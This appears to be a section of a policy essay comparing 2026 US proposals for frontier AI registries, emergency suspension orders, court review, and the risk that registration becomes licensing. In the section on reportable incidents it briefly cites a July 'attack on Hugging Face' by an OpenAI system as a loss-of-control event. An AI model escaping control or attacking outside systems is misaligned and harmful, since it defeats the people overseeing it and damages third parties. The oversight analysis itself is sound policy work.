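Several proposals in Washington this year would have given officials more information, more power or both. The table compares them.

| Proposal | What officials would learn | Power to stop a model | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act | Registration, plus access to the model itself 21 days before release | None over a company that complies | Introduced in July |
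| FRONTIER Act | Results of risk assessments by launch day; regular outside assessments of the largest companies | The commerce secretary can suspend it by order | In House committees since July 23 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Proof of reasonable precautions, on request | Some power to block releases, of unsettled extent | Talks stalled by September 29 |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators' warnings of imminent risk within 72 hours | Only if a federal court agrees | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised changes |
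| September commitment by six companies | Whatever the companies agree to share | None | Signed, but voluntary |

As of December, no official has any of these new powers. A bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

#### Early access without a veto

U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, is the closest to a registry in the ordinary sense. It would require companies to register each frontier model with the National Institute of Standards and Technology before releasing it. The bill defines frontier models by what they can do, not by training compute, and a company could contest the need to register.

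The company would also have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. In the water plant example, officials would have three weeks instead of one and could repeat the company's test. Operators of critical infrastructure and their software suppliers could use a secure test site to see how the model affected their own systems. A water utility might find and repair the flaw that the model exploits before the public could use the model.

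The government could use the information to strengthen likely targets before a model is released, which would reduce the danger without delaying the release. This is probably the best answer to the claim that information is useless without a power to block. However, it works only for some dangers. With three weeks' notice, one large utility may be able to repair its software, but thousands of small ones may not, and no one can make people resistant to a new virus in that time.

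The bill gives the NSA no way to stop the release. The agency would share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions", which a company could ignore. The penalty of at least $100,000 a day is for failing to provide access. Like removal from the 2023 registry, it punishes a company that withholds information from officials, but not one that shows them a dangerous model. The minimum penalty would also be less than 4% of daily revenue for a company earning $1 billion a year from its model, although the attorney general could seek more.

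#### An order from the commerce secretary

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would directly add the missing power to intervene. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party.

The bill's registration duty is nearly a copy of New York's. The main changes are that a large developer would renew its statement every year and pay $10,000 for each day it operated a frontier model without one. None of this would help an official with the water plant. The useful information would come from other duties. Developers would have to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments before or at release, and large ones would have to send the Commerce Department the same kind of summaries of internal risks that New York requires.

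The secretary of commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill divides this into stages:

- A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The secretary needs only a preliminary determination, and can skip advance notice if the danger is too close.
- The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must then decide within 30 days. The provisional order ends after 45 days at the latest.
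- A final order lasts 90 days and requires written findings. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with new findings each time.

In the water plant example, the secretary could read the company's report on Wednesday and stop the launch on Thursday. A company that defied the order would risk a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, a thousand times the penalty for failing to register. Anyone who willfully defied it could go to prison for up to ten years.

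The drawback of this speed is that no court can review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, unless the company argues that the law is unconstitutional. This gives a great deal of power to an official who may have only a few days to understand a technical report. If the secretary is wrong, a company that expected $1 billion a year from the model could have about $123 million in sales delayed before it reached a judge.

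The bill would also make the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials probably could not repeat the Fable 5 directive on that ground, though they might be able to if they gave a different reason.

#### Seeing more than they can stop

Even under this bill, officials would learn about many dangers that they couldn't act on. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident don't require any harm. For example, a company would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control within 72 hours. But the secretary could issue an order only after finding a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

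OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July would very likely have been reportable as a loss of control. It is less clear whether the secretary could then have suspended the model. The attack seems to have fallen far below the threshold for suspension, so the secretary would have had to argue that a similar attack might soon reach it. The gap between reporting and suspension is partly deliberate, since it makes sense to ask for reports of small failures and reserve drastic orders for large risks. However, the bill provides few measures in between. The department could require an extra outside assessment, but only of the largest developers.

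The power also depends on the compute threshold. An order could name only a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would normally also cover modified versions of that model and models that the developer or its affiliates later trained on its outputs. It could not cover a dangerous model that another company had built independently with less compute. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, so as algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed to train dangerous models, the secretary would gradually lose power over more of them.

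### Who has to go to court

Another dispute is whether the government or the company should have to persuade a judge. The Senate negotiators, including Majority Leader John Thune, had not settled this when their plans became public. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that federal courts would be involved if the government wanted to block a release. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would be up to the company to challenge the government's decision in court. Developers would also have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

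That demand would fill a gap in the registry proposals. A company that ran no safety tests and truthfully said so would have complied with the 2024 design, but it would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. But the negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

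Anthropic's draft puts the burden on the government, because the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court before it could block a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, so the main difference is the procedure. In the water plant example, the department would have to prepare its case, file it and win at least a temporary order by Monday.

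Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill would make a dangerous model very hard to stop. The judge would not defer to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. That omission is hard to defend, because a fair decision has to weigh both harms.

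A better argument for involving a judge early is that a court might have asked for a systematic evaluation in June, when the government effectively shut down Anthropic's own model without one. Anthropic has an obvious interest in early court review, but so does anyone who worries that officials could use safety powers to punish a company they dislike. A reasonable compromise would let the secretary stop a release for a week or two and then require a judge's approval to extend the stop. This would be fast enough for the water plant, and a company would wait days for a court instead of more than a month.

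### How power affects what companies report

Adding a power to block releases may also make the filings less informative. Under a pure registry, the company in the water plant example loses little by telling the truth. If the same report could keep its model off the market for months, the company would have a reason to describe the result vaguely or not run the test.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this by relying less on what companies say about themselves. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license independent organizations to assess the largest developers. The assessors would have access to a developer's records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. A developer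 could still skip a test, but it would have to explain why to outsiders who could see its records.

Anthropic's draft also calls for outside evaluators, but these evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. If he is right, the Commerce Department would be trying to persuade a judge with evidence from evaluators that companies chose partly because they found few problems.

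The FRONTIER Act's assessments would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer with $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework, but the audit would not have to assess the quality of the framework. Officials would still depend mostly on that developer's own tests, and the developer would know that a bad result could stop its launch.

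## Whether registration leads to licensing

Many opponents of a registry worry that once an office is collecting filings, lawmakers will let it approve or reject models, as some of this year's bills would partly do. These opponents have little objection to the initial filing itself.

### What the advocates wrote about later steps

The registry's advocates have never ruled out licensing. In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues wrote that registration is "an important foundational step" where policymakers and the public want licensing for some models, such as those that might manage the power grid. They pointed out that lawyers, hospitals, insurance companies and stockbrokers already need licenses. They also said disclosure and auditing might be enough without licensing.

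McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. They then list laws that a registry could make possible, including licensing based on a model's capabilities, uses or compute, limits on who may use the most powerful models, and mandatory off-switches. They also mention pauses in development for extreme cases.

The denial and the list are consistent, because McKernon and colleagues reject only excessive regulation and want evidence before any of these laws passes. They advise against making licensing part of the registry, since safety tests and standards are too immature for officials to enforce. But their position won't reassure anyone who thinks all licensing of AI models is excessive.

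In her 2026 article, Hadfield calls the registry a "seed crystal" for whatever agencies the evidence later supports. She favors "regulatory markets" as the next step. The government would set a goal, for example that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license competing private firms to turn the goal into detailed requirements, and each developer would choose a firm and meet its requirements. Although the government wouldn't license the models themselves, a developer that couldn't satisfy any of these firms would be in much the same position as one that couldn't get a license.

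Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed both steps at once. Under their framework, as Guha and colleagues describe it, one independent body would have registered advanced models and licensed the companies that deploy them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023. Licensing therefore had influential supporters before the United States had any registry, so it might pass without one.

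### What the critics of licensing say

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, is a prominent critic of AI licensing. According to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, he has written that licensing could stifle innovation, and that preventing unlicensed developers from training frontier systems would take "Orwellian" surveillance. A registry is a mild form of the surveillance that licensing would need, so his argument gives opponents of licensing a reason to distrust registration too, though TIME doesn't attribute this inference to him.

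The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* argues that licensing AI products would probably reduce competition, especially from small companies and open-source projects. But it describes registration as less burdensome than licensing and advises policymakers to compare a wide range of alternatives. A lawmaker could reasonably read the paper as a case for choosing registration over licensing.

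The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, makes the slippery-slope argument more directly. It says that China's algorithm registry began as a light requirement that applied after release and became a licensing system when regulators started withholding approval. It fears that if the White House vetted models before release, an administration could use its control over a company's revenue to extract concessions. This would be a serious drawback even if the government's safety tests were good.

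### How one law makes the next one cheaper

The law professor Volokh (2003) argues in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* that the people who decide on a second law may want something different from the people who supported the first. This is his answer to the common reply that lawmakers can pass the first law and refuse the second. He defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might like materially raises the chance that others will make one you oppose, whether or not somebody could draw a sensible line between the two.

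Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. Registration might do this by changing people's attitudes, seeming too small to be worth resisting, giving gun control supporters momentum, or discouraging gun ownership and so shrinking the group that votes against confiscation. Volokh finds none of these very plausible in this case. He takes two other mechanisms more seriously. A list of owners makes confiscation easier, because it shows police which homes to search, and it may also give police legal grounds for the search.

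Volokh illustrates the effect of lower costs with street cameras. Suppose 20% of voters oppose cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want both, but 30% of each of the last two groups would vote no because cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% of the vote and fails. A proposal for cameras alone gets 56%, which he assumes is just enough to pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and face recognition passes with 60%. The voters who wanted only cameras have helped create a system they oppose, even though no one has changed their mind about privacy.

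The same can happen with AI. Suppose lawmakers think licensing would bring benefits worth 10 and cost 14, in any unit. They reject it because it would leave the country worse off by 4. Then a registry is set up, with an office, trained staff and a way for customers to check models, which reduces the remaining cost of licensing to 8. Licensing now looks like a gain of 2, so lawmakers pass it.

This is bad only for people who value the benefits of licensing less than the lawmakers do. Someone who also values them at 10 should be glad that licensing has become worthwhile. Someone who values them at 3 sees a net loss of 5, and so has a reason to oppose the registry even if they like the registry itself.

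The example also assumes that a registry leaves the benefits of licensing unchanged. If lawmakers wanted licensing partly for early warning of dangerous models, a registry may already provide some of that. If the remaining benefit of licensing fell from 10 to 7, it would again be less than the cost, even at the lower cost of 8.

### What an AI registry would make cheaper

Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power a first law gives the government, and which later laws these would make easier.

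The information in a registry matters less for AI than for guns. Police don't know who owns millions of unregistered guns, but the largest AI developers are easy to find, so a registry would help mainly if its threshold were low enough to include little-known developers.

Staff who had read registry filings for several years could write better licensing rules, and lawmakers might trust them to do it. The registry's advocates count this expertise as a benefit, but it would probably also make licensing easier to introduce.

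Filings wouldn't solve the hardest problems of licensing, though. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a license that depends at least partly on those experiments. Officials would have to decide which experiments to require, what counts as passing, and which updates need a new license. Guha and colleagues compare choosing the experiments with car safety, where crash tests imitate common accidents. A general-purpose model has so many uses that nobody can list the equivalent accidents in advance.

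Review also takes time. Guha and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration's median review time was 2.8 years for drug applications from 1986 to 1992, and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. Even the shorter wait would probably keep an AI model off the market until competitors had replaced it. A registry wouldn't remove this delay. In the worked example, if a registry reduced the cost of licensing only from 14 to 11, licensing would still fail.

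Hadfield's automated check, which customers would have to use to confirm that a model is registered, is the closest equivalent to Volokh's cameras and would be the most useful tool for turning registration into licensing. Once thousands of businesses have built the check into their software, the government could enforce a license through it by changing what a developer must do to appear as registered.

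Volokh notes that a city could deliberately buy cameras that don't work with face recognition, so that adding it later stays expensive. Similarly, a registry could automatically issue a registration number as soon as a developer submits a complete form, and its public page could have no way to mark a model as suspended. Congress could pay to change the system later, but it would have to vote for the change.

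A ban on unregistered models also creates the legal power needed for licensing, because no one can sell a model without an entry in a government database. Lawmakers could turn registration into licensing by adding one condition for getting that entry. New York's filing requirement works partly this way, although the filing describes the company rather than its models.

### Whether the risk is worth taking

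Someone who wants registration but not licensing should support a registry if

V > Δp × L

where V is the registry's value after its own costs, Δp is the amount by which it raises the probability of licensing, and L is the loss that licensing would bring.

Suppose a registry has a benefit of 3, licensing would cause a loss of 40, and the registry raises the chance of licensing from 20% to 25%. The expected loss from the registry is 0.05 × 40, or 2, which is less than the benefit, so the registry is worth having. A common mistake is to use the whole 25%, which gives an expected loss of 10 and makes the registry look harmful, even though there would be a 20% chance of licensing without it.

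Two people can agree on how much a registry raises the chance of licensing and still disagree about whether the registry is worth having. If one of them thinks licensing would cause a loss of 200, perhaps because it would let a president punish disfavored companies, the same five-point increase adds an expected loss of 10, and the registry isn't worth it to that person. The loss also depends on the license's terms. A short safety review for a few models would do much less damage than a rule that let officials reject any model for any reason.

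Nobody has a good estimate of how much an AI registry would change the probability of licensing. Volokh calls for historical and statistical research on slippery slopes but admits it is hard to do. He notes that confiscation eventually followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia, but says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause it.

### A test for when registration has become licensing

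A registration law is at least partly a licensing law if the registration office can refuse, delay or revoke an entry for any reason other than missing or false information. This test is more practical than going by the law's name, because American regulators also use "registration" for licensing rules.

| Scheme | Power over a complete and honest filing | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 and 2024 registry proposals | None | Registration |
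| Hadfield's 2026 "off-switch" | Can suspend a risky model | Partly licensing |
| US pesticide registration | Can refuse or cancel because of risk | Licensing |
| US medical device listing | None over the listing, but riskier devices need a separate review | Registration alongside licensing |
| China's generative AI filing | Regulators withhold approval | Licensing |

By this test, Hadfield's latest proposal includes one licensing power, because officials could suspend a model even if its developer had registered it truthfully. Critics can object to that power without arguing that registration would later grow into licensing.

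#### Pesticides

Pesticide law is critics' clearest American precedent. A 1947 federal law required manufacturers to register pesticides with the Department of Agriculture before selling them across state lines. If officials objected to a product, its manufacturer could still register it "under protest". Congress ended that option in 1964. In 1972 it strengthened the law again, and the Environmental Protection Agency now weighs a pesticide's risks against its benefits before registering it. The process is still called registration, but Guha and colleagues treat it as a registration scheme that works as licensing.

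The change took decades, and public alarm about pesticides grew greatly in the 1960s. Congress might have created a licensing system even without a register. But it had a working register to build on, which is the situation Volokh's argument describes.

#### Medical devices

Registration and licensing can coexist, as they do for medical devices. Under Food and Drug Administration rules, registration doesn't mean approval, and companies may not suggest that it does. The riskiest devices generally need full approval as well as a listing.

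Congress created medical device listing and premarket approval in the same 1976 law, so listing did not lead to licensing in this case. In 1997 Congress exempted most devices in the lowest risk class from premarket review, which loosened the rules for those products.

#### China

According to the James Madison Institute, Chinese regulators came to withhold approval based on a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values". Hadfield describes a 2024 draft Chinese standard that would require a model to answer a set percentage of test questions "correctly", and she calls the system licensing.

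By the institute's account, Chinese officials turned a filing into an approval largely by refusing to finish the process until a company satisfied them. The case illustrates how officials can do this, but it is weak evidence about what American lawmakers would do, since the Chinese government already controlled what its citizens could publish and read online.

#### Who controls the clock

An American office could do the same on a smaller scale by repeatedly calling a form incomplete. Under a fixed notice period, a law might require a developer to file 21 days before release. If the period ends automatically, officials have time to read the filing but cannot extend the wait. But if each new question restarts the period, they can keep delaying the release by asking more questions.

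Securities law falls between the two. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must usually register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The staff may ask for clearer or fuller information, which can delay the sale by weeks or months. But if the company honestly discloses the risks, the commission can't reject an offering just because it looks like a bad investment. Federal law has worked this way since 1933, which is good evidence that a registration system can last for generations without officials judging the product.

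An AI law could further limit delay by treating a filing as complete unless the office identifies a specific missing fact within, say, five working days. Developers who filed false information would still face a penalty after that deadline.

### Filing duties that shrank

Governments sometimes cut back registers. Under a 1995 directive, organizations in the European Union generally had to notify a national authority before processing personal data by computer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) abolished that general duty when it took effect in 2018. According to its recital 89, the notifications had created administrative and financial burdens without always improving the protection of personal data.

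This shows that lawmakers can drop a filing duty that achieves too little. The GDPR freed most organizations from routine filing but kept a form of advance review for the riskiest projects. An organization must carry out an impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk, and if it can't reduce the risk enough, it must consult the authority before it starts. An AI registry could develop in the same way, which developers of ordinary models would welcome more than frontier developers would.

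The American register of company owners shrank much faster. A 2021 law required most small companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned or controlled them, so that criminals couldn't hide behind shell companies. The requirement took effect in January 2024 and applied to more than 30 million companies. In March 2025 the department exempted every company created in the United States, leaving only certain foreign companies subject to it.

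Millions of small businesses had a reason to complain about that register. An AI registry would cover only a few developers, so it wouldn't face the same popular opposition, though those developers have money and access to politicians. The closest precedent in AI policy also suggests that a registry would be scaled back, since the duty to report large training runs ended with the repeal of the 2023 executive order.

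Canada's gun laws show that a government can abolish a register and later pass a much stricter law without one. In 2012, Canada abolished its national register of ordinary rifles and shotguns. In 2020, it banned about 1,500 models of firearm that the government considered assault-style weapons.

These examples show that registration sometimes leads to licensing, as it did with pesticides, and sometimes doesn't. They can't establish how often it does, because advocates and critics both pick memorable cases. A fair count would have to include the many unremarkable registers that never changed.

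### What happens after a crisis

Supporters of registration reply that filings might show that licensing is unnecessary. McKernon and colleagues say that with better information, officials could make small interventions before a problem grows and provokes heavier regulation. For example, if several filings revealed the same weakness in a common safeguard, officials could ask the developers to fix it without calling for a new law.

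This is plausible, but filings reveal a danger more reliably than they rule one out, because a developer that has found no dangerous ability may have tested carelessly. Officials who read alarming test results every month may also become more interested in licensing than lawmakers who never see them. More information makes a well-founded decision more likely, and sometimes that decision will be to require a license.

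A related reply is that a crisis could produce a harsher law if no registry exists. Volokh accepts the general point that blocking a modest measure can make a stricter one more likely if the public becomes angry that nobody acted. The government's suspension of Fable 5 in June partly fits this pattern, because officials used a drastic power when they had little comparable information about other models.

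Whether a registry makes licensing more likely can depend on the chance of a serious AI accident. Suppose that after such an accident, Congress would pass a licensing law 60% of the time without a registry and 40% of the time with one, because better information would let it choose a narrower remedy. Without an accident, it would pass one 5% of the time without a registry and 15% with one, because the registry would make licensing easier to set up.

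| Chance of a serious accident | Licensing without a registry | Licensing with a registry | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10.5% | 17.5% | +7 points |
| 30% | 21.5% | 22.5% | +1 point |
| 50% | 32.5% | 27.5% | −5 points |

With these invented figures, the registry makes licensing less likely if the chance of an accident is above one in three. People who expect AI to cause a disaster may therefore see a registry as protection against a law passed in panic, while people who think a disaster is unlikely may see it mainly as a step toward licensing.

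The result depends heavily on the assumption that information makes Congress more restrained. After an accident, lawmakers might instead find licensing easier to adopt because an office and a system for checking models already existed. If licensing then passed 70% of the time with a registry, the registry would raise the chance of licensing in every row of the table. There is little evidence for choosing between these assumptions.

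### No-licensing clauses

Lawmakers can try to lower the risk that registration leads to licensing by writing a limit into the registration law. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) shows how such a limit can easily be weaker than it seems. The order sets up a voluntary process for developers to show their models to the government, but doesn't create a registry. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

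The order says that nothing in the section on this process authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, reports that the president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. The clause reflects that preference, but its legal effect is small:

- It says that one section doesn't authorize licensing, which is different from forbidding the government to require a license.
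- Another provision leaves the existing legal powers of every department and agency unchanged.
- The order creates no right that a company could enforce in court.
- The president, or a later one, can replace the order at any time.

The president signed the order on June 2. Ten days later, the government used export control law to suspend access to Fable 5. The clause didn't prevent this, because export control powers came from a separate law. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the suspension turned the voluntary framework into an emerging system of de facto licensing. This seems right about the pressure on companies, which now know that officials can remove a model from the market. But it doesn't show that registration leads to licensing, since the government acted under export control law and without a registry.

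Voluntary arrangements can also become hard to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that the review period, the group of trusted partners and a new center for sharing information about software flaws could become expectations that companies feel they must meet. The refuse-delay-revoke test should therefore apply to what officials do as well as to the text of the law. If every developer waits for the agency's informal approval before launching, the agency can delay a model without formal power to do so.

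A much stronger clause, written into the statute, could order the office to register every complete filing, list the only grounds for removal, and let a developer sue if officials added other grounds. It would have blocked the method the James Madison Institute describes in China, if the courts had been willing to enforce it. Such a clause mainly guards against officials who expand their own powers. It wouldn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law later, because one Congress can't prevent the next from changing a statute.

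### Expiry dates and other limits

An expiry date forces a registry's supporters to win another vote after a few years to keep it. This helps if the registry has achieved little and would otherwise survive mainly because nobody had bothered to repeal it. Congress has repeatedly renewed the Defense Production Act, for example, but it let the law behind the chemical security program expire.

An expiry date doesn't undo earlier spending. In Volokh's example, the law authorizing the street cameras could expire after five years, but the cameras would still be on the lampposts and 60% of voters would still want face recognition. An AI office would similarly leave behind trained staff and software that checks registrations. An expiry date would be more useful if the law also required the office to report what it had learned from the filings, so that Congress could judge whether the registry was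 worth keeping.

The Constitution could provide a more durable limit. Volokh argues that a firm right against the second step can make people more willing to accept the first, because they have less reason to fear that one will lead to the other. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies several grounds on which developers might challenge a licensing law, including the First Amendment and the right to fair procedures. But it finds that equal protection and some other constitutional claims pose little obstacle, and it advises lawmakers on how to avoid the remaining challenges. Courts might therefore uphold a carefully written licensing law.

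Volokh also suggests compromises in which each side gains something, so that neither looks like the winner and gathers momentum for its next proposal. A federal registry could, for example, give supporters information about each frontier model while replacing the overlapping state filings that developers dislike with one form and one deadline. Companies would then have a reason to oppose turning the registry into a licensing system, because that would take away much of what they had gained.
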